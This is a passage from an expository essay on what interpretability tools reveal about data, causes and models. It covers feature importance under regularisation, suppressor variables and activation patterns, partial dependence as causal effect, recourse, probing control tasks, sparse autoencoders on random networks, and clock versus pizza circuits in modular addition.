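| Linear model | 0.0571 | 0.0588 | 58.5% | 0.0619 | 90.0% |
| Random forest, strong setting | 0.0690 | 0.0540 | 8.0% | | |
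| Random forest, middle setting | 0.0672 | 0.0496 | 0.5% | | |
| Random forest, weak setting | 0.0612 | 0.0363 | 0% | | |
| Random forest, default setting | | | | 0.0592 | 57.5% |

With the correct logistic model, learner-specific and intrinsic importance are nearly equal. The linear model makes less use of $X_1$ than the data generating process allows, so the learner-specific importance of $X_1$ is smaller, and the minipatch method estimates it fairly accurately. The method's intervals contained the learner-specific importance in 86.5% of runs but the intrinsic importance in only 58.5%.

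With the linear model, the method for intrinsic importance also gave estimates that were too low. Its intervals did better, reaching 90% coverage, because they were about three times as wide. Estimating a population quantity did not make up for a poor learner. With random forests, this method's intervals also missed the intrinsic value in more than 40% of runs.

The forests' results are harder to explain. In the strong setting, the minipatch intervals contained the learner-specific importance in only 11% of runs, even though that importance was close to the intrinsic value. The learner-specific importance was a fixed reference, but each run produced its own ensemble with its own importance, so the 11% doesn't measure how often the intervals contained their actual target. Either way, a scientist who used the flexible learner's narrow intervals to draw conclusions about the population would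 nearly always have been wrong.

### The HIV antibody data again

The simulation had 60 independent features, while real data often contain hundreds that overlap. Zhao and Williamson also reanalysed the data on the HIV antibody VRC01, with the features in 14 overlapping groups. They used logistic regression with a lasso penalty for both methods.

Both methods ranked the antibody's binding sites, the CD4 binding sites and the sites exposed on the virus's surface among the most important groups. The first two were expected from biology. The minipatch method also gave a fairly high value to sites where sugar molecules may affect VRC01. This agreement supports the choice of method more than it supports conclusions about the virus, because both analyses used the same data and the same kind of learner.

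The two methods agreed less on single features within the antibody's binding sites. The minipatch method gave many features small positive values with narrow intervals, while the intervals for intrinsic importance were wider and often included zero. Several features near positions 463 to 466 appeared in both lists. Zhao and Williamson think the information is spread over many correlated features, so they consider the results for groups more stable and easier to interpret.

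Another of their simulations shows a difficulty with overlapping groups. It had 2,000 cases, 800 features and 14 groups, of which three contained all the predictive features and shared many of them. Both methods identified these three in all 500 runs, but the minipatch method gave each of them exactly the same average importance, 0.080, compared with 0.052 to 0.054 for the intrinsic method. To leave out a group, the minipatch method discards every model that contains any of that group's features. Each of the three groups shared features with the other two, so leaving out one meant leaving out all three, and the method could not divide the predictive information among them.

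### What regularisation does

Most learners that predict well are regularised, meaning they accept some bias to reduce variance. The penalty in the earlier snow example adds 0.5 times the sum of squared coefficients to the squared error. The best penalised model with both stations has a squared error of 0.326. The best one without the first station has an error of 0.530, and the best one without the second has an error of 0.361. The importances of the first and second stations are therefore 0.204 and 0.035, compared with intrinsic values of 0.19 and 0.

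The second station looks useful although it adds no information. The model can split the weight between two similar features, which makes the sum of squared weights smaller, so the penalty distorts the predictions less. Refitting therefore does not guarantee a value of zero for an irrelevant feature either.

Regularisation can still help, because a model without a penalty may have a much larger excess error when there are few cases and many features. A penalty chosen by cross-validation will usually weaken as data accumulate. It makes sense to choose the penalty separately for the full and the reduced model, since the excess errors of both affect the importance.

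Regularisation also affects Rashomon sets. In the COMPAS analysis, the upper limit of 3.61 for reliance on age, priors and the felony charge was the highest that any model in the regularised class could reach, regardless of how well it predicted. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that COMPAS may rely on these features more than that.

A penalty can also remove good models from the Rashomon set. In an example by Donnelly, Katta and colleagues, each leaf adds 0.01 to a tree's loss, so a tree with two leaves that predicts perfectly has a penalised loss of 0.02. A threshold below 0.02 excludes this tree. In their experiments, Rashomon sets without a correction left out necessary models even with 500,000 cases. To correct for this, they raise the threshold by the largest possible penalty, which widens the range of importance.

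Minipatches have a similar effect without an explicit penalty. Cheng and Zheng (2026) note in *LOCO-AdaMP* that training on random subsets of features acts much like a penalty on squared coefficients. If each minipatch contains few features, most models are trained without any given feature, so its importance in the ensemble is small. Their version samples features more often if they looked important in the previous round. In simulations with 200 cases, this improved the predictions and raised the importance of the strongest features over successive rounds.

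They state that their intervals describe the trained ensemble, not the population, but they also report how often the method finds the features that matter in the simulated process. In one test, a weak but real feature had a correlation of 0.9 with an irrelevant one. Their method often gave the real feature an interval above zero, while the intervals from the older methods included zero. The procedure can also reinforce its own mistakes, because a feature with low importance enters fewer minipatches, which keeps its importance low in the next round. This helps if the feature is noise, but it could also suppress a real feature that scored low in the first round by chance.

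## Whether a pattern in the data reveals causes or mechanisms

"The data generating process" can mean either the joint distribution of the features and the outcome or the mechanism that produces that distribution, such as snow melting and running into a river. A scientist who confuses the two can draw a wrong conclusion even from a model with no excess error.

A perfect predictor determines only part of the distribution. Under squared error, for example, it does not determine how widely outcomes scatter around their mean or how common each combination of features is. Even the whole distribution would not determine the mechanism. The snow at the first station may feed the river, or the station may be in the next valley and get the same weather as the snowfield that feeds the river. Both arrangements can produce the same records, with $x_1$ as the optimal predictor, but removing the snow around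 the station would lower the river only if that snow feeds it.

Freiesleben and colleagues illustrate the difference with their example of student grades. A model trained on school records can show how strongly grades in Portuguese and mathematics are associated, but it cannot by itself show whether tutoring in Portuguese would raise mathematics grades, or whether a particular student would have done better in mathematics if she had been tutored in Portuguese as a young child. They hold that interpreting such a model reveals associations, and that causal conclusions require additional causal assumptions.

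### A sensor that records only noise

Brain researchers often train a linear model to recognise from many sensors what a person is doing or seeing. Many then read a large weight as a sign that the brain region near that sensor is involved. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, show why this is a mistake with an example of two sensors. The first records the brain signal $s$ mixed with a strong disturbance $d$, such as the heartbeat. The second records only the heartbeat:

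$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

The model has to predict $s$. Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers $s$ exactly, so the best linear model is $x_1 - x_2$. The model's two weights are equal in size, although no brain signal reaches the second sensor. Statisticians call a feature like the second reading a suppressor, because it improves the prediction by cancelling noise in another feature.

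Suppose that the signal and the heartbeat are independent, with variances of 1 and 4. The measures from earlier sections then have the following values.

| Measure | First sensor | Second sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Weight in the optimal predictor | 1 | −1 |
| Permutation importance, marginal sampling | 10 | 8 |
| Permutation importance, conditional sampling | 2 | 1.6 |
| Intrinsic importance | 1 | 0.8 |
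| Leave-one-covariate-in importance | 0.2 | 0 |

The model makes no errors, so a poor fit cannot explain these numbers. The second sensor's weight correctly shows that the model relies on that sensor, since the predictions would be useless if it failed. The weight also correctly shows that the signal depends on the second sensor's reading given the first's, because a reading of 2 at the first sensor could come from the brain or the heart, and the second sensor shows which. Only the bottom row shows that the second sensor carries no information about the signal by itself.

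In another example by Haufe and colleagues, the best combination of two sensors gives the one without the signal twice the weight of the one with it. The correlation with the task a person is performing is 0.83 for the sensor with the signal, 0.04 for the other sensor and 0.92 for the combination. Regularisation does not solve the problem, because a penalty on the weights contains no information about where the signal is.

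Whether this matters depends on the purpose. A device that lets a paralysed patient communicate should use the heartbeat sensor, because it makes the device more accurate. But the weights could mislead a surgeon deciding where to cut, because a sensor that picks up the signal can get a small weight and one that doesn't can get a large one.

The problem extends beyond the weights of linear models. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived formulas for many popular explanation methods on a problem with two features, and found that most of them give a suppressor non-zero importance. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) counts this as a defect, arguing that suppressors have no statistical association with the outcome. A suppressor has no such association by itself, but it does in combination with the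 feature whose noise it cancels. The importance of 0.8 correctly measures how much the sensor adds, but it is a mistake to take it as evidence of where the signal is.

### From weights to activation patterns

Haufe and colleagues also offer a remedy. A model that computes the signal from the sensors is a backward model, $\hat s = W^\top x$. A forward model runs the other way and describes how the signal appears at each sensor:

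$$x = A\hat s + \varepsilon$$

The coefficients in $A$ are called activation patterns. They are what a researcher needs in order to see which sensors pick up the signal. Haufe and colleagues prove that every linear backward model has exactly one matching forward model whose noise is uncorrelated with the extracted signals, and that its patterns are

$$A = \Sigma_x W\, \Sigma_{\hat s}^{-1}$$

Here $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the sensors and $\Sigma_{\hat s}$ that of the extracted signals. With a single signal, the formula amounts to a separate regression of each sensor on the model's output. For the two sensors above, the output has variance 1, so the pattern is

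$$\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 4 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The second sensor now gets zero, as it should.

The transformation was tested on 100 simulated datasets with 64 sensors each. The weights of a logistic regression had a correlation of 0.44 with the true pattern, which rose to 0.65 with one kind of penalty and 0.76 with another. After the transformation, the correlations were between 0.96 and 0.99. The untransformed weights were consistently large in a corner of the sensor grid that contained no signal, so a significance test would have wrongly confirmed a signal there.

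However, the covariance of each sensor with the recorded task, calculated one sensor at a time, recovered the true pattern equally well. For ordinary least squares this is no accident, since the formula then gives a pattern proportional to those covariances. The full model improves the prediction but adds nothing to the map. (The transformation is more useful when nobody has recorded the signal and an algorithm has to extract it from the sensors.)

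The result also depends on how well the model extracts the signal. A poorly fitted model such as $x_1 - 0.5\,x_2$ leaves half of the heartbeat in its output. Its activation pattern is $(1.5,\ 1)$, so the heartbeat sensor again appears to carry the signal. The transformation also cannot separate processes that occur together. If a person's heart beats faster during the task, the heartbeat sensor really is associated with the task, and its entry in the pattern will not be zero.

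The formula applies only to linear models. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the idea by approximating a non-linear model with a linear one around a single case and then transforming the linear model's weights. On a benchmark of non-linear tasks, this method assigned importance to fewer irrelevant features than the alternatives did.

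Even a correct activation pattern shows only where the signal is present. Haufe and colleagues suggest that interpretable methods could, in extreme cases, help a surgeon decide where to cut without damaging a brain function. A covariance does not justify this suggestion, because a region may receive a signal from elsewhere without being necessary for the function.

### When partial dependence is a causal effect

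In some circumstances, a predictive model does reveal what would happen if someone changed a feature in the world. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, noticed that partial dependence with marginal sampling has the same formula as the back-door adjustment, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in 1993 for estimating causal effects without an experiment. Applied to the optimal predictor, it reads

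$$\mathbb{E}\big[Y \mid do(X_j = x)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[f_0(x, \tilde X_{-j})\big], \qquad \tilde X_{-j} \sim P(X_{-j})$$

The right-hand side is always the partial dependence. It equals the causal effect on the left under two conditions:

- The feature does not affect any of the other features.
- The other features block all confounding, meaning every connection between the feature and the outcome that does not come from the feature's own effect, such as a common cause.

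Under these conditions, cases that agree on all the other features differ in $X_j$ only for reasons unrelated to the outcome. The difference in their average outcomes is then the effect of $X_j$, and averaging that difference over the other features gives the effect for the whole population.

The formula needs neither condition when $Y$ is a program's output instead of the real outcome, as Janzing and colleagues showed.

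Marginal sampling is therefore useful outside audits too. Suppose that the weather determines the snow at both stations, and only the snow at the first station feeds the river. The optimal predictor's marginal partial dependence on the second station is flat, which correctly implies that shovelling snow there would not change the river. With conditional sampling, the slope is 0.9, which correctly describes the association but not the causal effect.

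Zhao and Hastie applied the formula to air pollution and house prices in 506 areas of Boston. They assumed that pollution did not affect the other recorded features, such as crime and the age of the houses, and that these features accounted for all confounding. In three models, prices barely changed with pollution until it reached a fairly high level, then dropped. Zhao and Hastie note that an unrecorded factor could still explain the drop.

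The first condition fails for distance from the city's employment centres. In the raw data, prices rise with distance. But when the other features stay fixed, the price predicted by a random forest falls with distance, mainly in areas very close to the centre. Zhao and Hastie suggest that distance also affects prices through other features, since districts near the centre may have more crime.

A small calculation shows how the sign can flip. Let $D$ be distance, and let the crime rate $C$ and the price $Y$ follow

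$$C = -0.5\,D + \text{noise}, \qquad Y = -D - 3\,C + \text{noise}$$

Partial dependence on distance has a slope of −1 because it holds crime fixed. But an area one unit further out also has 0.5 units less crime, which adds 1.5 to the price, so the total effect of distance is +0.5. The slope of −1 correctly describes what buyers would pay for a shorter journey at the same level of crime, but someone who took it for the total effect would get the direction wrong.

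Partial dependence also fails when the outcome causes the features, as in the brain recordings. The slopes there are 1 and −1, but tampering with a sensor does not change the brain signal. The second condition does not hold because the brain signal affects the first sensor directly, and because holding the first sensor's reading fixed creates an association between the signal and the heartbeat.

A hospital can harm patients by acting on a pattern without considering how it arose. Zhao and Hastie describe a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma. Their risk was lower because the hospital sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide who could go home would deny these patients the treatment that had kept their risk low.

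The two conditions are not enough if the model is far from optimal. Zhao and Hastie judged that the partial dependence of fuel consumption on acceleration could be read causally in data on 398 types of car. Models from three learning algorithms all showed a small effect, but its shape differed between them. Zhao and Hastie recommend using partial dependence plots to suggest causal hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses in a carefully designed study.

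### What reliability and faithfulness leave out

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that a model that predicts well and an explanation that describes it correctly are not enough to learn how the world works, however good both are. Many scientists think they are enough. Reliability is how well the model's predictions match real outcomes, and faithfulness is how well the explanation matches the model. Neither shows "whether the model works as the phenomenon works".

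They support the argument with three cases, and the model agrees more closely with the world in each successive case. In the first, a 2021 study, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee examined neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The networks relied partly on the markers that label the left or right side of the image. Swapping a marker between a positive and a negative image changed the output much more than swapping a random patch of the same size, so the explanation was faithful to the networks. But the positive and negative images came from different sources with different markers, and the networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals.

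Testing at new hospitals exposes such a problem only if the misleading feature is related to the disease differently there, and in the second case it isn't. Suppose sick patients everywhere lie on the table in a different position from healthy ones. A model that uses the position and a model that uses signs of the disease then make the same predictions for every available patient, so more data of this kind can't distinguish them. The researchers would need an image of a sick patient in a healthy patient's position. They would have to alter an image or find a ward where everyone lies the same way, and both require knowledge from outside the model.

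In the third case, the model is right about every possible input and uses no misleading features. But two such models can compute the same outputs by different steps, and at most one of them works as the world does. Faithful explanations of the two models would therefore describe different steps. A scientist who happens to have the matching model forms a true belief about the world only by luck, because with the other model she would have had equally good evidence for a false belief.

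Oh and Jin consider the reply that one could build causal assumptions into the model. They accept that the explanation may then describe real causes, but point out that the modeller supplied those causes and did not learn them from the model.

They conclude that reliability and faithfulness cannot show how a phenomenon actually works. These properties may help suggest how it could work, though even a suggestion worth pursuing needs support from theory, similar systems or an experiment.

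### Link uncertainty

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that the main obstacle to learning from a model is "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon being studied. Sullivan considers this a greater obstacle than the model's opacity.

Sullivan starts with a simple simulation by the economist Thomas Schelling. Two kinds of coin on a grid stand for people of two races, and a coin moves if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. The grid ends up segregated. This shows how mild preferences could produce segregation, but not that they do so in any real city. Surveys provided limited evidence for that only years later, and gathering it didn't require knowing more about the program's code.

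Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque. One recognises skin cancer from photographs, and doctors already have good evidence that a mole's appearance is connected with cancer. Another predicts many diseases from medical records, partly by using doctors' earlier decisions to order tests. The third predicts from dating-site photographs whether a person is gay. Given five photographs of each man, it correctly identified which of two men was gay 91% of the time. Its developers took this as support for a theory linking sexual orientation to hormones before birth, although the network also used grooming and the way people pose. Sullivan thinks that we can learn most from the skin cancer network and least from the last one, and that the difference is explained only by how much outside evidence connects what each network uses to what it predicts.

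The comparison is a good argument that understanding a program's internals is not enough. But the skin cancer example supports less than it may seem to, because a mole's appearance is a symptom of cancer. The network can help explain why a doctor should take a biopsy, but not why the patient has cancer.

Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, objects that Schelling's simulation is a misleading comparison because machine learning models already have an empirical basis. Scientists still do not know the causal mechanism behind the dependencies the models find, which Jensen calls "mechanism uncertainty". The term fits the medical records well, since the network was trained on data from real patients, whereas Schelling's coins were not based on data. The X-ray networks show that the link can be uncertain too. They relied on an association with the markers that was real in the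 training images but did not hold at other hospitals.

### How much depends on the word "structure"

Oh and Jin define the structure of a phenomenon as its "causal, mechanistic, or counterfactual organisation", which excludes merely predictive regularities. Their conclusion therefore does not conflict with that of Freiesleben and colleagues, who claim only that a good model can reveal properties of the joint distribution. If the Portuguese grade carries information about the mathematics grade that the other features lack, that is a fact about students, and a scientist can learn it from a model without assuming that the model's internal steps resemble anything in a student's mind.

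The definition also combines causal effects with mechanisms, which need different evidence. Two perfect models with different internal steps have the same partial dependence, because partial dependence depends only on their outputs. If the back-door conditions hold, both models therefore give the correct causal effect. So a claim about the effect of changing a feature requires knowledge of how the data arose, but it doesn't require the model to work as the world does. Oh and Jin are right that this knowledge must come from outside. Their third case is a strong objection only to claims about the steps between cause and effect.

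Much, but not all, of the dispute is therefore about words. Freiesleben and colleagues treat an association as knowledge about the phenomenon, while Oh and Jin would not count it even as a serious hypothesis without outside support. The X-ray example supports Oh and Jin. The markers did carry information about infection in that collection of images, but that information was useless to a doctor. A claim about an association is useful only if it names the population it holds for, and someone has to judge whether that population is the right one.

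Experiments can supply some of the missing knowledge. Freiesleben and colleagues mention training methods that combine observational data with data from interventions, so that the model keeps predicting well after someone changes a feature. Interpretations of such a model can then describe causal effects in the world.

### Advice that changes only the prediction

The difference between prediction and cause matters for recourse, which is advice for people who want to reverse a decision. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2021), in *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, point out that an action can make a model's prediction about a person more favorable without improving the outcome the model is meant to predict.

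For example, suppose that an employer predicts programming skill $Y$ from an applicant's training $X_1$ and the amount of code they have published, $X_2$. Training improves skill, and skilled people publish more:

$$Y = X_1 + U, \qquad X_2 = Y + V$$

If $U$ and $V$ are independent and normal with mean zero and variance one, the optimal predictor is $0.5\,x_1 + 0.5\,x_2$. An applicant who publishes two more units of trivial code raises the prediction by 1 without becoming more skilled. One more unit of training raises both the applicant's skill and the prediction by 1. Half of the increase in the prediction comes directly from the training, and half comes from the additional code that a more skilled person publishes.

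*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) compares three ways of choosing the advice. A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the inputs that reverses the decision. It treats each input as separately adjustable, so it would count a gain of only 0.5 from the extra training. Causal recourse includes the knock-on effects and counts the full gain of 1, but would still recommend trivial code if that took less effort. Improvement-focused causal recourse, which König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022) introduced in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, recommends only actions that are likely to improve the real outcome, so it would recommend training.

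Advice that only changes the prediction may also stop working. If many applicants publish trivial code, published code becomes a worse sign of skill. Suppose this raises the variance of $V$ from 1 to 3. When the employer retrains the model, the best weight on published code falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the same amount of trivial code gains an applicant half as much. The relationship between training and skill has not changed, so an applicant who took a course still benefits.

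If a lender's or employer's model stops predicting well once people act on the advice, the lender or employer might refuse someone who followed it and really improved. König and colleagues therefore also use causal knowledge to design the decision system, so that its predictions stay accurate and people who improve are likely to be accepted.

Improvement-focused recourse requires the right causal model, which a predictive model does not provide. One version needs only a graph of which variables affect which, but it relies on average effects, which are less accurate for any one person. An applicant who wants to contest the decision needs an explanation of the program rather than advice on how to improve.

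## The same question about the internals of neural networks

The features so far have been inputs, such as snow depths, incomes or amino acids. Some researchers instead study what happens between a neural network's inputs and its output. Each layer of a network turns one list of numbers, called activations, into another. A probe is a small model trained to predict a property of the input, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations. A feature direction is a weighted combination of activations that takes high values when the input has a particular property. A circuit is a part of the network that researchers credit with a particular behaviour.

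All of these describe one fitted model, but people often read the findings as evidence of what training taught the network, or of how networks of its kind solve a task. Some tools, such as probes, must themselves be trained, so a result can reflect the tool more than the network.

### What a probe can learn by memorising

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) examined probes on ELMo, a language model that represents each word as a vector that depends on the rest of the sentence. A linear probe on the first layer identified a word's part of speech, from 45 categories, with 97.2% accuracy. ELMo's vectors might encode the grammar of the sentence, or they might only identify each word, and the probe might have memorised the word's usual part of speech.

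A control task measures how much a probe can memorise. It gives every distinct word a random tag and keeps that tag wherever the word appears, so "cat" might always count as a preposition. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
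|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units learned the random tags nearly as well. Its accuracy on the real task is therefore weak evidence about ELMo. On another task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe of this kind had 92.3% accuracy, compared with 93.0% on a random rule.

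The two layers also ranked differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on the second layer (96.6%) but more selective (31.4). Its accuracy on the random tags must therefore have fallen from 71.2% on the first layer to 65.2% on the second, although the type of probe was the same. So accuracy on the control task depends both on the probe and on how easily it can read a word's identity from the layer. Hewitt and Liang suggest that easier access to word identity could explain the first layer's small lead in accuracy.

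*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects to control tasks for a related reason. Its probe had an accuracy of 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. That gap would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but other experiments in the paper suggested otherwise. The paper therefore questions the assumption that a network can contribute nothing to a random task. The objection seems right, since the network contributes the identity of the word.

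A good control has to match the shortcut that a probe might use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether transplanting an internal state from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to a correct direct answer. Transplants from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting the state's position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

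The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity as a sign that the network encodes the property. But a probe shows only that the information is present, and the network may not use it. Conditional Shapley values have the same limitation, since they can credit a feature that the model ignores.

### Readable features in a network that has learned nothing

A probe looks for a property that the researcher has chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead searches the activations for feature directions without being told what to look for. It is a small network that rewrites a list of activations $a$ as a much longer list $z$ that is mostly zeros, then reconstructs the activations from it:

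$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b)\big), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts the matrices and the offset $b$ to make $\hat a$ close to $a$. Each entry of $z$ is called a latent and has its own direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. Researchers hope that each latent stands for one recognisable concept, even if the network represents more concepts than it has activations.

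In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) asked whether the method would also find readable latents in a network that had learned nothing. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the trained weights with random numbers. They trained sparse autoencoders on both the original and the randomised models. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many latents as activations, with 32 latents active at a time.

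To score a latent, another language model read passages that activated it and wrote a description of the latent. The same model then used the description to judge whether the highlighted words in further passages were the ones that activated the latent. The description is good if these judgments are accurate.

For the largest Pythia model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, but for the smallest, the random versions scored lower. As a control, Heap and colleagues kept the trained weights but gave each word a new random vector every time it occurred, and the scores fell almost to chance.

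This control suggests where the readable latents come from. A random network still treats the same word in a similar way each time, so patterns in the text survive in the activations. Heap and colleagues show this for a single layer. Suppose the inputs are $x = Dz + \text{noise}$, where only a few entries of $z$ are active at a time. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z + W \cdot \text{noise}$$

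The sparse $z$ is unchanged, but the directions are now $WD$. They also found signs in artificial data that a random network can make activations look sparser than its inputs, but they did not determine which effect explains their results.

A latent that responds to percent signs in a random network is real, because the network does respond to them in that way, but it would be wrong to conclude that training put the latent there. A latent that mirrors the input text provides information mostly about the text.

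The trained models did differ from the random ones in a way the scores didn't reflect. Heap and colleagues measured how widely a latent's activity is spread over different words, using the entropy $-\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$, where $p_t$ is word $t$'s share of the activity. A latent that responds to a single word has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight words has an entropy of 3. In trained models, entropy increased in later layers, which fits the idea that these layers represent more abstract concepts. In random models it tended to be lower, with latents responding to one or a few words. But high entropy alone doesn't show that a latent is abstract, because the control with new random vectors also had high entropy.

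Heap and colleagues leave open the possibility that sparse autoencoders find some of what a trained model has learned. They cite earlier work on networks that process chess games, where autoencoders recovered much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that language is unusual because a rare word such as "serendipitous" is already close to a concept, while a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare. Their experiments cover one family of models, so the overlap between results for trained and random networks may be smaller in others.

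### When the interpreting tool depends on a random seed

A latent can also reflect chance in the autoencoder's training. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on the same layer of the same Pythia model, with the same text in the same order, and changed only the random seed that set their starting weights.

Each autoencoder had 32,768 latents in no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm to find the pairing between autoencoders with the greatest overall similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction). Only 42% were shared. For a larger autoencoder on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents, the figure was 30%. When they trained nine autoencoders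 on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the others.

Many of the unshared latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. Its closest match in the other autoencoder responded to something unrelated. A clear description therefore doesn't show that another run would find the same latent.

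The overlap was higher for autoencoders that penalise the total activity of the latents than for TopK autoencoders. Earlier studies of smaller autoencoders with such a penalty had found that more than 90% of latents were shared. Longer training also increased the overlap, while adding latents reduced it.

The language model was fixed throughout, so these results don't show that language models trained with different seeds learn different features. Suppose that $g$ is a number that summarises an explanation, such as the share of latents that concern legal text. Its total variance over networks and autoencoders is

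$$\mathrm{Var}(g) = \mathbb{E}_F\big[\mathrm{Var}(g \mid \hat f)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_F\big(\mathbb{E}[g \mid \hat f]\big)$$

The first term comes from the autoencoder's seed with the network held fixed, and the second comes from differences between networks. Paulo and Belrose studied the first kind of variation. A researcher who retrains the network and then trains one autoencoder on each version sees both kinds mixed together.

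They conclude that a set of latents is a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a complete list of the features a model "truly" uses. A claim about a single latent can still be reliable, because anyone can check that a certain direction in Llama responds to percent signs, whichever seed was used to find it. But the number of latents, or the absence of a concept from the list, may be specific to one training run of the autoencoder.

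### Whether networks learn the same algorithm

Modular addition is a good test of whether different networks solve a problem in the same way, because it is simple and has a known answer. The task is to add two whole numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by, say, 59. Neel Nanda and colleagues analyzed a transformer trained on this task and found that it worked like a clock, placing each number $a$ on a circle at the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/59$ for some whole number $k$, and adding the two angles.

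Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that similar networks could use another method, which they named the Pizza. It takes the midpoint between the two points on the circle:

$$\tfrac12(E_a + E_b) = \cos\!\big(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big)\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big)$$

The midpoint's direction depends on the sum of the numbers, as it should, but its distance from the centre depends on their difference. The two methods therefore give different scores to a possible answer $c$:

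$$\text{Clock: } \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \big|\cos\big(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big)\big|\,\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

Both scores are highest when $c$ is the correct answer. But with $k = 1$, the Pizza's score for the correct answer is 1 when the two numbers are equal and only 0.027 when they are 29 apart. A network that uses the Pizza needs several circles with different values of $k$, because a correct answer that scores low on one circle can score higher on another.

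Zhong and colleagues compared two transformers, one with ordinary attention, which lets a network weigh its inputs differently from case to case, and one with constant attention. Both were perfectly accurate. When they examined the constant-attention network one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its scores and the Clock formula about 75%. As they gradually increased the strength of attention, the networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks switched at a higher strength.

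The strength of attention is a setting of the learner, so the switch shows that different learners can produce different algorithms. Changing only the seed would not have revealed the switch. *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) warns that models trained with different seeds but the same settings are a "small biased slice" of what an architecture can produce. The choice between clock and pizza also leaves out many models, since only 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained to perfect validation accuracy arranged the numbers in circles.

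A later paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), argues that the differences are smaller than they look and describes a general procedure that covers both methods. The procedure resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. In this account, each neuron responds to a group of numbers close together on one of the circles, and the network combines several circles to single out the answer. The number of circles grows roughly with the logarithm of the modulus (59 in the addition example). The paper accepts that Clock and Pizza circuits may carry out this procedure in very different ways, much as two programs can implement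 the same search with different data structures.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the Clock does not occur in practice. They examined the neurons belonging to one circle in each of two networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained, a Clock and a Pizza. In both networks, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variation, and the points formed a filled disc, as expected of a Pizza. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the neurons also responded to the two inputs in very similar ways whether attention was ordinary or constant.

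This is strong evidence that the first layer after attention works similarly in the two kinds of network, but weaker evidence that they run the same algorithm from beginning to end. In Zhong and colleagues' measurements, the scores for correct answers depended strongly on the difference between the inputs in one network and only weakly in the other, and a similar first layer doesn't explain why. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained a simpler type of network whose points formed the surface of a doughnut. They count this network as part of the same family because flattening the doughnut in a certain way gives the disc. Whether all these networks "learn the same algorithm" depends partly on how much detail the description of the algorithm includes.

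A description of one network can't answer such questions. Researchers who study language models have begun to repeat their analyses across training runs. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), for example, looks for parts of the model Pythia-14M that help with ambiguous words and repeats the analysis on nine versions trained with different random seeds.

### One network, many circuits

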